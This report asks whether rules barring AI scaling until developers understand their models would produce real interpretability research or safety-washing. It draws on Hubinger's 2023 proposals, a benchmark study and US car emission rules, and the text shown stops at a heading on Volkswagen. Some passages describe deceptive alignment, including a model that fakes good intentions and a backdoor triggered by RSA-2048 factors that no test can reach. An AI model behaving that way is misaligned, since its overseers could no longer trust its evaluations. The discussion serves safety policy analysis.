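# Do interpretability gates on AI scaling produce real research or safety-washing?

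## What an interpretability gate is and what safety-washing means

An interpretability gate is a rule that bars an AI developer from training or releasing a more powerful model until it can show that it understands the inner workings of its models to a stated degree. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its outputs. Scaling means training more capable models, mainly by using more computing power, more data and better methods. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed such a rule in 2023, but no developer has yet worked under a strict one.

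Supporters expect a gate to draw money and staff into interpretability, because developers would need the research to resume scaling. Critics expect safety-washing, in which a developer under commercial pressure accepts weak evidence that it understands its models, or rewrites the rule, and tells the public that the models are safe. Who is right depends partly on how well anyone can explain a large model today.

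### Why developers cannot explain their own models

Engineers build a language model by designing a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers (the model's parameters) until the outputs score well. They do not write the steps the model follows to answer a question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the learned strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers" in its post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

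Examining a model's neurons one by one is of limited help because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis is that a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, and spreads each concept over many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output. It adds that nobody can yet give the kind of quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often require.

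One way researchers look inside a model is by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. They record that activity on many labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and the probe learns to tell the two apart from the activity alone. A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. It also detects a correlation, so the model may carry the information without using it.

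A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. People can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. But the reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

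Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, for instance by turning a feature up, and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. This provides the causal evidence that a probe lacks. Circuit tracing links features into an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on the way to an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes these graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps, a fair qualification given the state of the method at the time.

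The technology news site VentureBeat reported a small example of the methods working together. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active first, and the model then used them to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The swap makes the explanation convincing because the answer changed as the explanation implied it would.

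But the reasoning from Dallas to Austin is familiar, so anyone can check the explanation. A gate would have to answer harder questions, such as whether a model would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues call the habit of choosing tasks because they are easy to study "streetlight interpretability", and note that attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful.

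### The four parts of a gate

AI companies already use another kind of gate. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses "evaluation gates" in company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that dates from 2023. These gates are usually if-then commitments, in which the developer applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. They mostly test what a model can do. An interpretability gate would have the same if-then form but would require evidence of how well the developer understands the model.

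Any such gate has a trigger, a standard of evidence, a judge and a consequence. The trigger is the event that makes the rule apply. It could be a planned training run above some size, a model crossing a capability threshold, or a release.

The difficult part of a gate is setting the standard of evidence, because "we understand this model" is not testable as stated. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in a more testable way, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A gate based on this definition could require the developer to predict from the model's internals how it will act on inputs that an outside team has withheld, or to find a flaw that the team has planted.

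At present, the developer usually decides whether the evidence is good enough. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer chooses which kinds of risk to consider, sets the limits and then "judges its own mitigations sufficient", so the company under scrutiny also decides which risks society should tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little external assessment of whether companies follow their own frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

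Finally, failing the gate must have consequences. These differ widely among the company frameworks that the same report compares. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at its "Critical" level until safeguards meet the required standard. Meta's rules out release at "High" and stops development at "Critical". Under the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, the company should respond to the top risk score by completing a detailed risk assessment and getting approval from an independent committee, and the example given is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee. That committee may still stop a bad model, but the framework doesn't require it to.

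Three other kinds of commitment resemble an interpretability gate but don't make scaling depend on interpretability. With a spending pledge, a company promises resources, such as a share of its computing power, but may keep scaling whatever the research finds. A disclosure duty requires a company to report information but doesn't require it to delay scaling. California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, is an example. A research target names a result and perhaps a date, but a company that misses it can still release its next model on schedule. Any of the three might help interpretability research a lot, but because none is a gate, a burst of research after a pledge is only indirect evidence about what a gate would do.

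### What counts as safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on greenwashing, which means making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is. Grey and Segerie use it when companies misrepresent gains in general capability as gains in safety. They also use it when companies design evaluations that their systems are likely to pass, or play down worrying results. Critics of gates mostly fear this second kind.

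A stricter definition is useful for judging actual cases. In this report, a claim counts as safety-washing only if it goes further than the evidence, someone uses it to justify going ahead with training or release, and whoever makes the claim gains by it. For example, a company would be safety-washing if it could label only a small fraction of a model's features but announced that it could now see what the model was thinking, and cited this as a reason to release it.

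The tests exclude motive because outsiders can rarely find out what an executive believed, though they can compare a claim with the evidence available at the time.

An honest mistake is not safety-washing, because the claim matched the evidence people had when they made it. Such mistakes are common in interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues describe "interpretability illusions", persuasive explanations of a model that later proved false. A company that kept citing such an explanation after learning it was false would not be making an honest mistake. Honest optimism is not safety-washing either. A researcher who predicts that the problem will be solved within five years, and presents this as a forecast, has not overstated any result. Openly dropping a safety rule may be reckless, but it is not safety-washing, because the company is not presenting itself as safer than it is.

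### What the benchmark studies found

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the word a narrower, measurable meaning in *Safetywashing*. They examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to report safety scores, measure anything beyond general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the single axis along which the models differ most, to combine each model's twelve scores into one capabilities score. That axis captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% when the models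 come in the same order on both and −100% when the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used in research on supervising AI) | 77.7% |
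| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general-ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like further tests of general ability. This comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because a score pooled from twelve tests is steadier than a score from any one of them. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with general capability and training compute. A company could raise its score on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and call the increase safety progress. On the benchmarks for sycophancy and biological weapons, however, more capable models scored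 worse.

A correlation shows only that safety-washing is possible, but the paper also gives an example of a company doing it. Google DeepMind reported performance on one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that part as a plain question-answering control. The paper also lists three ways safety-washing arises: work passes as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, companies pick flattering metrics for public relations, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Later writers use the word in the same sense. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), for example, applies it to ordinary capability scaling that "masquerades as safety progress".

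Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their figures therefore do not show whether interpretability evidence, which a gate would rely on, is more or less open to this kind of abuse. But the lack of benchmarks is itself a weakness, because outsiders have no agreed score to check a company's claim to understand its model against.

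Suppose now that a benchmark does measure something separate from general ability. Does a good score then mean less harm? Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks with questions like this in mind, and their answer is discouraging. Some 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that people already know about. And 79% boil safety down to a pass or fail rate, which ignores how bad each failure would be. (The team coded the benchmarks by hand and regards the counts as indicative.)

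The deeper problem, as Yu and colleagues describe it, is that a benchmark score is a proxy of a proxy. A benchmark's designers use a set of prompts to represent real harm, then use a number to represent the model's responses to those prompts. Halving a toxicity score therefore does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. Yu and colleagues warn that strong scores can foster "a false sense of security". They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

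A gate would turn some measure of understanding into such a target, and a great deal of money would depend on meeting it. Interpretability research has already run into a small version of this problem. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active at a time, on the assumption that people find sparse descriptions easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues report signs that this assumption fails when sparsity is optimised hard enough, though researchers dispute how serious one of those signs is.

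### Four things a gate could produce

An interpretability gate may lead to useful research, research aimed only at passing the test, acceptance of weak evidence, or abandonment of the rule. Supporters predict useful research, while critics predict weak evidence or abandonment. Research aimed only at passing the test fits neither prediction well, because it involves real investment but doesn't produce real understanding.

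If a gate produces useful research, the benefits should be visible outside the gate. Other laboratories would adopt the methods, and the methods would find faults in working models that behavioural tests had missed. They would also have to outperform simpler techniques on real tasks that nobody had chosen to suit them, a standard that Sharkey and colleagues thought the field seldom applied. Budgets and publications will rise even if the gate leads only to research aimed at passing its test. The signs of such research are that its methods stop working when someone changes the model or the task, or that it clusters around whatever the test contains.

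One can tell whether the judge accepted weak evidence by comparing that evidence with the requirement the developer wrote beforehand. It would be a clear sign if the requirement was "we can explain why the model behaves this way" but the accepted evidence amounted to "we looked and found nothing alarming." Another would be if the company made its release decision without addressing limitations its own researchers had documented. Accepting weak evidence is the result most likely to meet the definition of safety-washing.

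When a developer abandons an interpretability gate, the written rule changes, and the timing of that change can indicate why. A developer may have good scientific reasons to revise a standard, but a revision made shortly before a model would have failed it suggests commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

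A gate can also produce one result and then the other. It might lead to several years of good research, and then the company might drop it the first time it would have stopped a model. Even crediting the gate with the good research would require a comparison with what companies would have done without it, because they have their own reasons to study their models and might have funded the work anyway.

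## The 2023 proposal to stop scaling until developers understand their models

Evan Hubinger made the case for an interpretability gate in two posts on forums used by AI safety researchers. In March 2023 he argued that safety standards should test how well developers understand their models. In October he described how such a test might come to determine whether a company could scale. By then he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as he disclosed at the top of the October post. He states on his forum profile that his posts do not represent the company's positions. Both posts offer an argument about incentives and report no experiments, and commenters criticized most parts of the argument.

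### Why behavioural tests might miss deception

Hubinger wrote *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* in March 2023, just after OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, which reported the model's capabilities and safety tests. One test checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and survive without human help. Hubinger thought tests like this were a good way to find out what a model can do, but he doubted that they could show whether it has the goals its developers intended.

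His reason was that a model can fake good intentions much more easily than it can fake incompetence. If a model pretends to be bad at a task, the developer can train it further on that task, and the training pushes it to reveal what it can do because poor performance scores badly. A model that pretends to be well-behaved already scores well, so the training doesn't push it to stop pretending. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it has other goals and behaves well only because doing so serves them.

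Hubinger thought that checking a finished model for deception could turn out harder than finding a training process that reliably produces honest models. Detecting deception means outwitting a capable model that is trying to hide it, which preventing deception may not require.

He also worried that regulators would settle on the wrong test. If outside auditors could examine only a model's behaviour, and not its internals or earlier versions saved during training, a deceptive model might pass. He feared that once people equated passing with safety, it would be nearly impossible to get companies to work on preventing deception. So he proposed testing understanding partly to avoid a kind of safety-washing that behavioural tests encourage.

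### What a developer would have to prove

An understanding-based evaluation would require developers to show that they understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". Hubinger wanted to pair this with capability tests, so that the standard of understanding would rise as models became more capable. He would also have kept behavioural tests, because they catch many other failures and might find the first deceptively aligned model for researchers to study.

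Hubinger set two main requirements for the evaluation. It had to test for enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, which was hard to specify because it wasn't clear anyone had ever understood a model that well. It also had to leave the choice of method open, since the best techniques might change. Hubinger explicitly did not ask for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. A sound argument that the training process would produce a safe model could also count. The March proposal is therefore broader than an interpretability gate, and a developer might satisfy it without much interpretability research.

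In follow-up comments, he said the evaluation should give guarantees about the worst case. A developer's explanation that only has to hold on average, over a narrow set of inputs, may fail on the rare input that causes a disaster.

Hubinger then considered three existing techniques and found each insufficient. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a model produces some behaviour. The researcher states which parts of the model matter, then replaces activity in the other parts with activity from unrelated inputs. If the behaviour survives, the explanation passes. But a developer could claim that the whole model matters for every behaviour, which would leave nothing to replace, and the explanation would pass without explaining anything.

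A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with penalising explanations for their size and letting an adversary look for parts that the explanation wrongly treated as unimportant. This would deal with the trivial explanation but not necessarily with rare inputs, because causal scrubbing measures performance over some chosen set of inputs. Hubinger thought that using all the training data as that set would help a lot but might not be enough.

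In an auditing game, one team prepares models that differ in hidden ways and another team uses interpretability tools to tell them apart. Success is evidence that the tools work, but it doesn't show that a developer understands the model it wants to release. Hubinger therefore saw auditing games as one possible component of an evaluation.

The remaining technique is to have the developer predict how its model will behave in new situations. This is appealing because whether a model will turn on its developers is a question about its future behaviour. But a developer can predict a good deal without understanding the model, for example by studying the web text it learned to imitate, or by training a similar model and observing its behaviour.

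The prediction that matters most also cannot be tested, because a deceptive model could wait for a signal that testers cannot produce. The usual example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has publicly factored it. A model that misbehaved only when it saw those factors would pass every test its developer could run.

These objections also apply to a gate based on planted flaws or withheld inputs. Requiring predictions to come from the model's internals would rule out the trick of training a second model, but the judge would then have to check how the developer reached its answer as well as whether it was right.

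In the comments on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger also suggested asking a developer to correct a fault solely by removing training data. Almost anyone can patch a fault by training the model on examples of it, but choosing the right data to remove requires knowing which data taught the model what. A reader pointed out that retraining a leading model for each fault would cost too much, and Hubinger agreed that someone would have to find an approximation.

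The other idea was to require developers to explain exactly why every past failure happened. Its advantage is that real failures, rather than the developer, would determine what needs explaining. But as Hubinger acknowledged, it would work only while failures remained small enough to recover from. A judge would also still need a way to recognise a persuasive explanation that was false.

### From voluntary promises to a hard gate

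By October the public debate was about pausing AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, had published an open letter calling on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hubinger sympathised, but objected that pause advocates rarely specified the conditions for ending a pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) he argued that they should write those conditions into companies' scaling policies.

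The definition he used, from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), already calls for a policy to specify when further scaling would be too dangerous. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.) Hubinger's story of how this could lead to an interpretability gate has five steps:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain abilities and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Early on, capability tests do almost all the work, by showing that models are too weak to seize control from people. The policies openly admit that nobody knows what would prove a stronger model safe.
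2. Governments use the voluntary policies as the basis for binding regulation.
3. Researchers work out how to test understanding before anyone has to write the rules for models that might be capable of a takeover.
4. Governments make that test a hard gate for those models.
5. Companies reach that level of ability. Either they have solved mechanistic interpretability well enough to pass, or they cannot scale until they do, "forcing a reroute of resources from scaling to interpretability".

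Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well and said he did not expect it to happen by default. He thought companies would sign up fairly easily because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and people give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. But by the time those conditions apply, the future profits have become present ones, and the company has much more reason to want the rule changed.

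The proposal also depends heavily on researchers working out in time how to test whether developers understand their models. The gate cannot motivate that work, because it puts no pressure on companies until it exists. In the comments, Hubinger distinguished solving interpretability from knowing how to tell whether someone has solved it. A company facing a gate has a strong reason to work on interpretability but a much weaker one to develop a demanding test of its own work.

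### The incentive argument and its four premises

The last step is where supporters expect research to come from. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The gate binds, so a developer that fails it really does stop scaling.
2. Delay is costly.
3. Interpretability research shortens the delay.
4. No cheaper way through the gate exists.

If all four hold, a company will fund interpretability even if its managers care only about profit, which is the main advantage of a gate over an appeal to conscience.

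Hardly anyone in the debate disputed that delay has drawbacks. But those drawbacks give a company a reason to get past the gate by any available means, and research is only one of them. In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, aaguirre argued that a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling now. That pressure discourages companies from starting a pause and encourages them to end one quickly. Adam Scholl, another commenter, quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Amodei meant this as a point in the plan's favour, but Scholl took it as evidence that part of the appeal of RSPs was how little they constrained scaling.

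### Would the gate bind?

A gate that applies only to dangerous models needs a reliable way to recognise them. Hubinger wrote that careful capability tests could do this. The AI researcher David Krueger strongly disagreed, arguing that people often find new ways to get more out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and that a model connected to tools can do more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that his claim was probably too strong, but replied that such improvements were generally small compared with the gains from scaling. His reply looks weaker now that developers train their leading models to reason at length before answering.

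Hubinger also expected dangerous abilities to rise together, so that measuring almost any of them would give enough warning. One reader thought this would stop being true once companies had to pass the tests, because they would work to suppress the specific abilities being measured.

Even a perfect trigger achieves nothing if the company ignores it. Few supporters of RSPs expected promises alone to be enough. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post in favour of RSPs, said that RSPs could not replace regulation. It argued that they created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures came too slowly. One critic noted that the policies let a company break its commitments if it feared losing the race to a less careful rival, but thought that this exception was right.

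Joe Collman, one of the more persistent critics, suggested that companies publish separate policies for acting alone and for acting under an agreement between companies or countries, probably with at least three levels in all. A company could then admit that it wanted stricter measures than it could promise alone. Hubinger replied, noting that he was no lawyer, that antitrust rules currently made agreements between companies impossible and that the White House would have to create an exemption. On enforcement, he mainly argued that his plan never relied on promises alone, because governments take over at the second step. He said that governments know how to respond when 80% of companies have adopted a standard and the rest are racing ahead.

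At the start of 2025, a commenter revisited the post and judged that the plan looked worse in light of events since. The commenter thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would have a reasonable RSP if advanced AI arrived soon. Even Anthropic had not added requirements for AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models, about a year and a half after publishing its policy. The commenter also thought durable regulation of American companies unlikely, and the closest thing to it, the European Union's AI Act, might not last. The commenter still considered voluntary RSPs useful if companies were open about when they would proceed without reasonable safety.

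Hubinger has since written that a later version of Anthropic's policy clearly specifies the ASL-4 thresholds, and that the company tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release. That answers part of the complaint, but a threshold only determines when stricter safeguards apply, not whether those safeguards include any understanding of the model.

A later commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* accused the post of switching between two meanings of "RSP", a regulation and a voluntary commitment. The commenter thought that the commitments had materialized but hardly any of the regulation had. Hubinger can fairly reply that he listed regulation as a separate step. But the incentive argument needs a binding gate, and without regulation the company that wants to scale also enforces the rule.

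### Would research shorten the wait?

A company will pay for research to end a delay only if it expects the research to work. Several commenters doubted it would work soon. An employee of Redwood Research thought theory and interpretability were both unlikely to show that a model would never attempt harm, even if the total research and development done to date doubled several times. The commenter aaguirre wrote that it may not even be possible to mitigate the risks of the next generation of systems.

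Hubinger agreed that his plan fails if nobody learns how to test understanding. He argued that it was unfair to criticise the plan for this, because every hopeful story about advanced AI currently assumes a solution to some unsolved problem. Another commenter answered that asking critics for a better plan makes hidden assumptions harder to expose. Hubinger's argument works as a defence of his honesty, since he had stated his assumption openly, but it gives companies no reason to invest in the research. If managers think the research will take decades or fail, they'll get better value from lobbying to change the rule.

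The Redwood employee also described a legitimate way to avoid the research. Developers could try to make a "control argument", which shows that a model cannot cause a catastrophe under their safeguards even if it tries to. Such arguments might soon support what the employee called barely acceptable safety for AI of around human level, with perhaps a 1 to 5% chance of catastrophe a year, but they probably wouldn't work for far more capable systems. A gate that accepted control arguments would redirect money into control research and do little for interpretability, though it would involve no safety-washing if companies described the evidence accurately.

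### Is there a cheaper way through?

The most serious objections concerned weak evidence. The commenter aysja feared that the demand for concrete tests would lead researchers to measure whatever was easy to measure, and compared this to neuroscience. Researchers there record reaction times and electrical activity in the brain, because they can, while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, and call the result a finding about attention. According to aysja, many of them will privately admit that they still have basically no idea what attention is, but the experiments continue because grant applications need numbers.

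Pressure for results in AI, aysja predicted, would produce an appearance of understanding, because pretending to know is easier than admitting ignorance. Papers and passed tests would then lead both researchers and the public to overestimate how much anyone knew. This could happen without anyone lying, but it would still be safety-washing if a company overstated the results to justify a release.

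Collman objected that Anthropic had postponed defining its higher safety levels and that Hubinger wanted policies to include an explicit placeholder for a future test of understanding. Collman thought this suggested that companies would eventually fill the placeholder with the strictest standard they could meet while continuing to scale. Collman proposed starting with extremely conservative default limits and relaxing them only after outside experts had reviewed a compelling argument. Hubinger had also urged governments to make tests of understanding mandatory once good ones existed, but Collman replied that the need for a test does not depend on whether one exists.

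Hubinger's strongest argument is his answer that nobody in 2023 knew how to measure understanding, so any test written then would have been too easy to game. A company could have passed it, claimed to understand its models, and cited the official standard as proof. Openly leaving the test unspecified at least lets readers see that something is missing. His own survey of techniques includes an example of a reasonable-sounding test that can end up certifying nothing, since a trivial explanation can pass causal scrubbing.

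One critic feared that an RSP could look adequate to governments without being adequate, which would be worse than an obviously weak policy. Hubinger shared the worry and said he had written the post partly to attract public scrutiny. The critic proposed instead that a policy state what the test must achieve and name the people who would have to approve it. For example, a test might count only if at least two of Krueger, Wei Dai and Abram Demski agreed that it met the requirement.

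This avoids much of Hubinger's difficulty, because a company can choose a judge before anyone has invented the test. It also makes tampering easier to see, because replacing a named sceptic with a friendlier expert is hard to hide, while lowering a technical standard can look like routine revision. But the company still chooses the names, and three respected people can be wrong about a subject that nobody yet understands. Companies might also refuse to make such a commitment. A commenter elsewhere in the thread remarked that if no company would commit to any criterion it didn't strongly expect to meet, RSPs would amount to a way of avoiding a pause.

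### An illustration of the choice in figures

The following figures are invented to show how the incentives interact. Suppose a gate stops a developer from scaling, and each month of delay costs it $0.5 billion. If it does nothing, others will take 24 months to work out how to understand its models. If it spends $1 billion on research, the wait falls to 6 months. It could also assemble weak evidence for $0.1 billion and resume at once, but if someone exposes the evidence as weak, fines and lost business will cost it $5 billion.

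| Course | Calculation (billions of dollars) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 24 × 0.5 | 12 |
| Do the research | 1 + 6 × 0.5 | 4 |
| Pass on weak evidence | 0.1 + chance of exposure × 5 | 0.1 to 5.1 |

Research costs 4 billion, which is 8 billion less than waiting, as supporters of a gate expect. Weak evidence costs 0.1 + 5p billion on average, where p is the chance of exposure. That comes to 2.6 billion at a 50% chance, and it exceeds the cost of research only if p is above 78%. Few companies would expect a chance that high, because outsiders have no agreed way to check a claim of understanding.

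A costlier delay strengthens the case for research over waiting, but it strengthens the case for weak evidence even more. If the delay costs 1 billion a month, waiting costs 24 billion and research costs 7 billion, so research saves 17 billion. Weak evidence costs at most 5.1 billion, so it is the cheapest course even if exposure is certain.

The example understates the cost of research by assuming that it will succeed. If research has an even chance of failing, and the developer waits the full 24 months anyway when it fails, the average cost of research rises to 8.5 billion at the original cost of delay. That is still less than the cost of waiting, but more than the cost of weak evidence, whatever the chance of exposure.

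Regulation that stops every competitor at once would help, because a developer loses less from a delay when its rivals aren't pulling ahead. If that halved the original cost of delay to 0.25 billion a month, research would cost 2.5 billion and would be the cheaper option whenever the chance of exposure exceeded 48%. Doubling the penalty to 10 billion instead would help slightly more, lowering that threshold from 78% to 39%. A competent judge whom the developer cannot influence would help more than either change. If such a judge is sure to reject weak evidence, the developer can only wait or do the research, and research costs a third as much as waiting.

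## US car emission rules, which produced both new technology and cheating

Since the 1970s, carmakers in the United States have faced a legal gate comparable to the one Hubinger proposed. A manufacturer may sell a new model only after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that its exhaust meets federal limits. In 1970 Congress set limits that existing technology could not meet, an approach known as technology forcing. The industry responded with a burst of research, years of lobbying for delay and, in some cases, fraud.

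### A deadline with an escape hatch

Carmakers had been slow to cut exhaust emissions while doing so was voluntary. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the case was settled. Customers were also unlikely to press for cleaner cars. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, the president of the Society for Automotive Engineers supported the new law because he thought buyers would not choose to pay more for them.

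The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required manufacturers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Congress left the choice of technology to the manufacturers. It also let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, if manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that no effective technology was available. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, and the National Academy of Sciences' findings had to support it.

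Manufacturers said the limits were impossible. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, was among those who warned that the limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles". In the spring of 1972 Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and others applied for the extra year, but William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused.

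His evidence was thin. Manufacturers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test cars, of which only one met the limits, and nobody had driven any of them the 50,000 miles for which a car had to comply. So the EPA multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions it used 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, so a car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would pass by the EPA's factor, at 0.24 grams, and fail by the Academy's, at 0.75.

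The manufacturers appealed, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges accepted that a regulator could rely on predictions, but they required the EPA to show that its method was reliable enough to outweigh actual tests. They also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. About one American job in seven depended on car production, and the judges wrote that the EPA's theoretical power to shut down the industry if its cars failed "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

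In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but imposed interim limits, stricter in California than elsewhere. His reasoning appears in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no emission controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
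| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require a catalytic converter on every new passenger car sold there. Converters turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, so each manufacturer would learn to mass-produce converters without risking its whole output. Converters appeared on 1975 models. Honda and Chrysler tried to meet the interim limits with new engine designs instead, which the law allowed.

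The deadlines for meeting the original limits kept moving back. In the Congressional Record (1973), one senator argued that one more year of delay was not enough and proposed two. By 1975 the final deadline had moved to 1978, and according to the Congressional Record the manufacturers wanted a five-year freeze. In 1977 Congress amended the law to postpone the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the other two until 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

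Even so, the rules eventually cut car pollution. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970 and attributes most of the improvement to the catalytic converter.

### What happened to research

Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules affected innovation. They searched American patent records by keyword and category, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 successful applications for emission-control patents filed by companies between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall mid-decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then climbed again as Congress tightened the limits in 1990.

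To test whether the rules explained this pattern, the researchers measured the rules' strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment. In each of seven periods, they compared that cost with the number of patent applications a year later, allowing for the overall level of car patenting. Higher costs were associated with more applications in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when the two most demanding laws came in, but not in the other periods. This was true of both carmakers and their suppliers. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), adds that the early rules temporarily made American firms more innovative than foreign firms selling in the same market.

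This is decent evidence that a strict rule can lead companies to do research, though each estimate rests on only four or five years of data. A patent count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the three-way converter, which reduces all three pollutants at once. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether companies had funded this work by cutting other research.

The fall in patents during the 1970s is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues partly attribute it to the 1977 postponement, but it began before then, and earlier delays may have weakened the incentive. They also suggest that companies may have developed the three-way converter by the middle of the decade and needed only to perfect it. In that case, patenting fell partly because the research had succeeded.

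Companies also responded differently. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law. *Regulator credibility* reproduces a passage from Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008) that attributes this suggestion to Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*. Chrysler had some reason for doubt, since the appeals court also expected regulators not to enforce the law. The incentive to do research depended on what managers thought would happen if they failed, and the three big American companies seem to have reached different conclusions.

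The court noticed that relaxing the limits late could also hurt the company that had worked hardest to meet them. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors missed the deadline, the EPA would probably relax the standard to a level General Motors could meet. Ford would then have prepared to build cars that were cleaner than the law required but drove worse than its rivals'. A company that expects this has a reason not to get too far ahead of its competitors.

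The settlement of the 1969 case barred manufacturers from sharing research on emission controls, which Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* says led to an "information vacuum." The EPA helped fill that vacuum when it held public hearings on whether to grant delays and compelled companies to hand over test data, a benefit that patents don't capture. An interpretability gate with similar powers could help researchers even in years when it didn't stop any developer from scaling, because it would bring out results, including failures, that developers now have little reason to publish.

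### How Volkswagen passed the test

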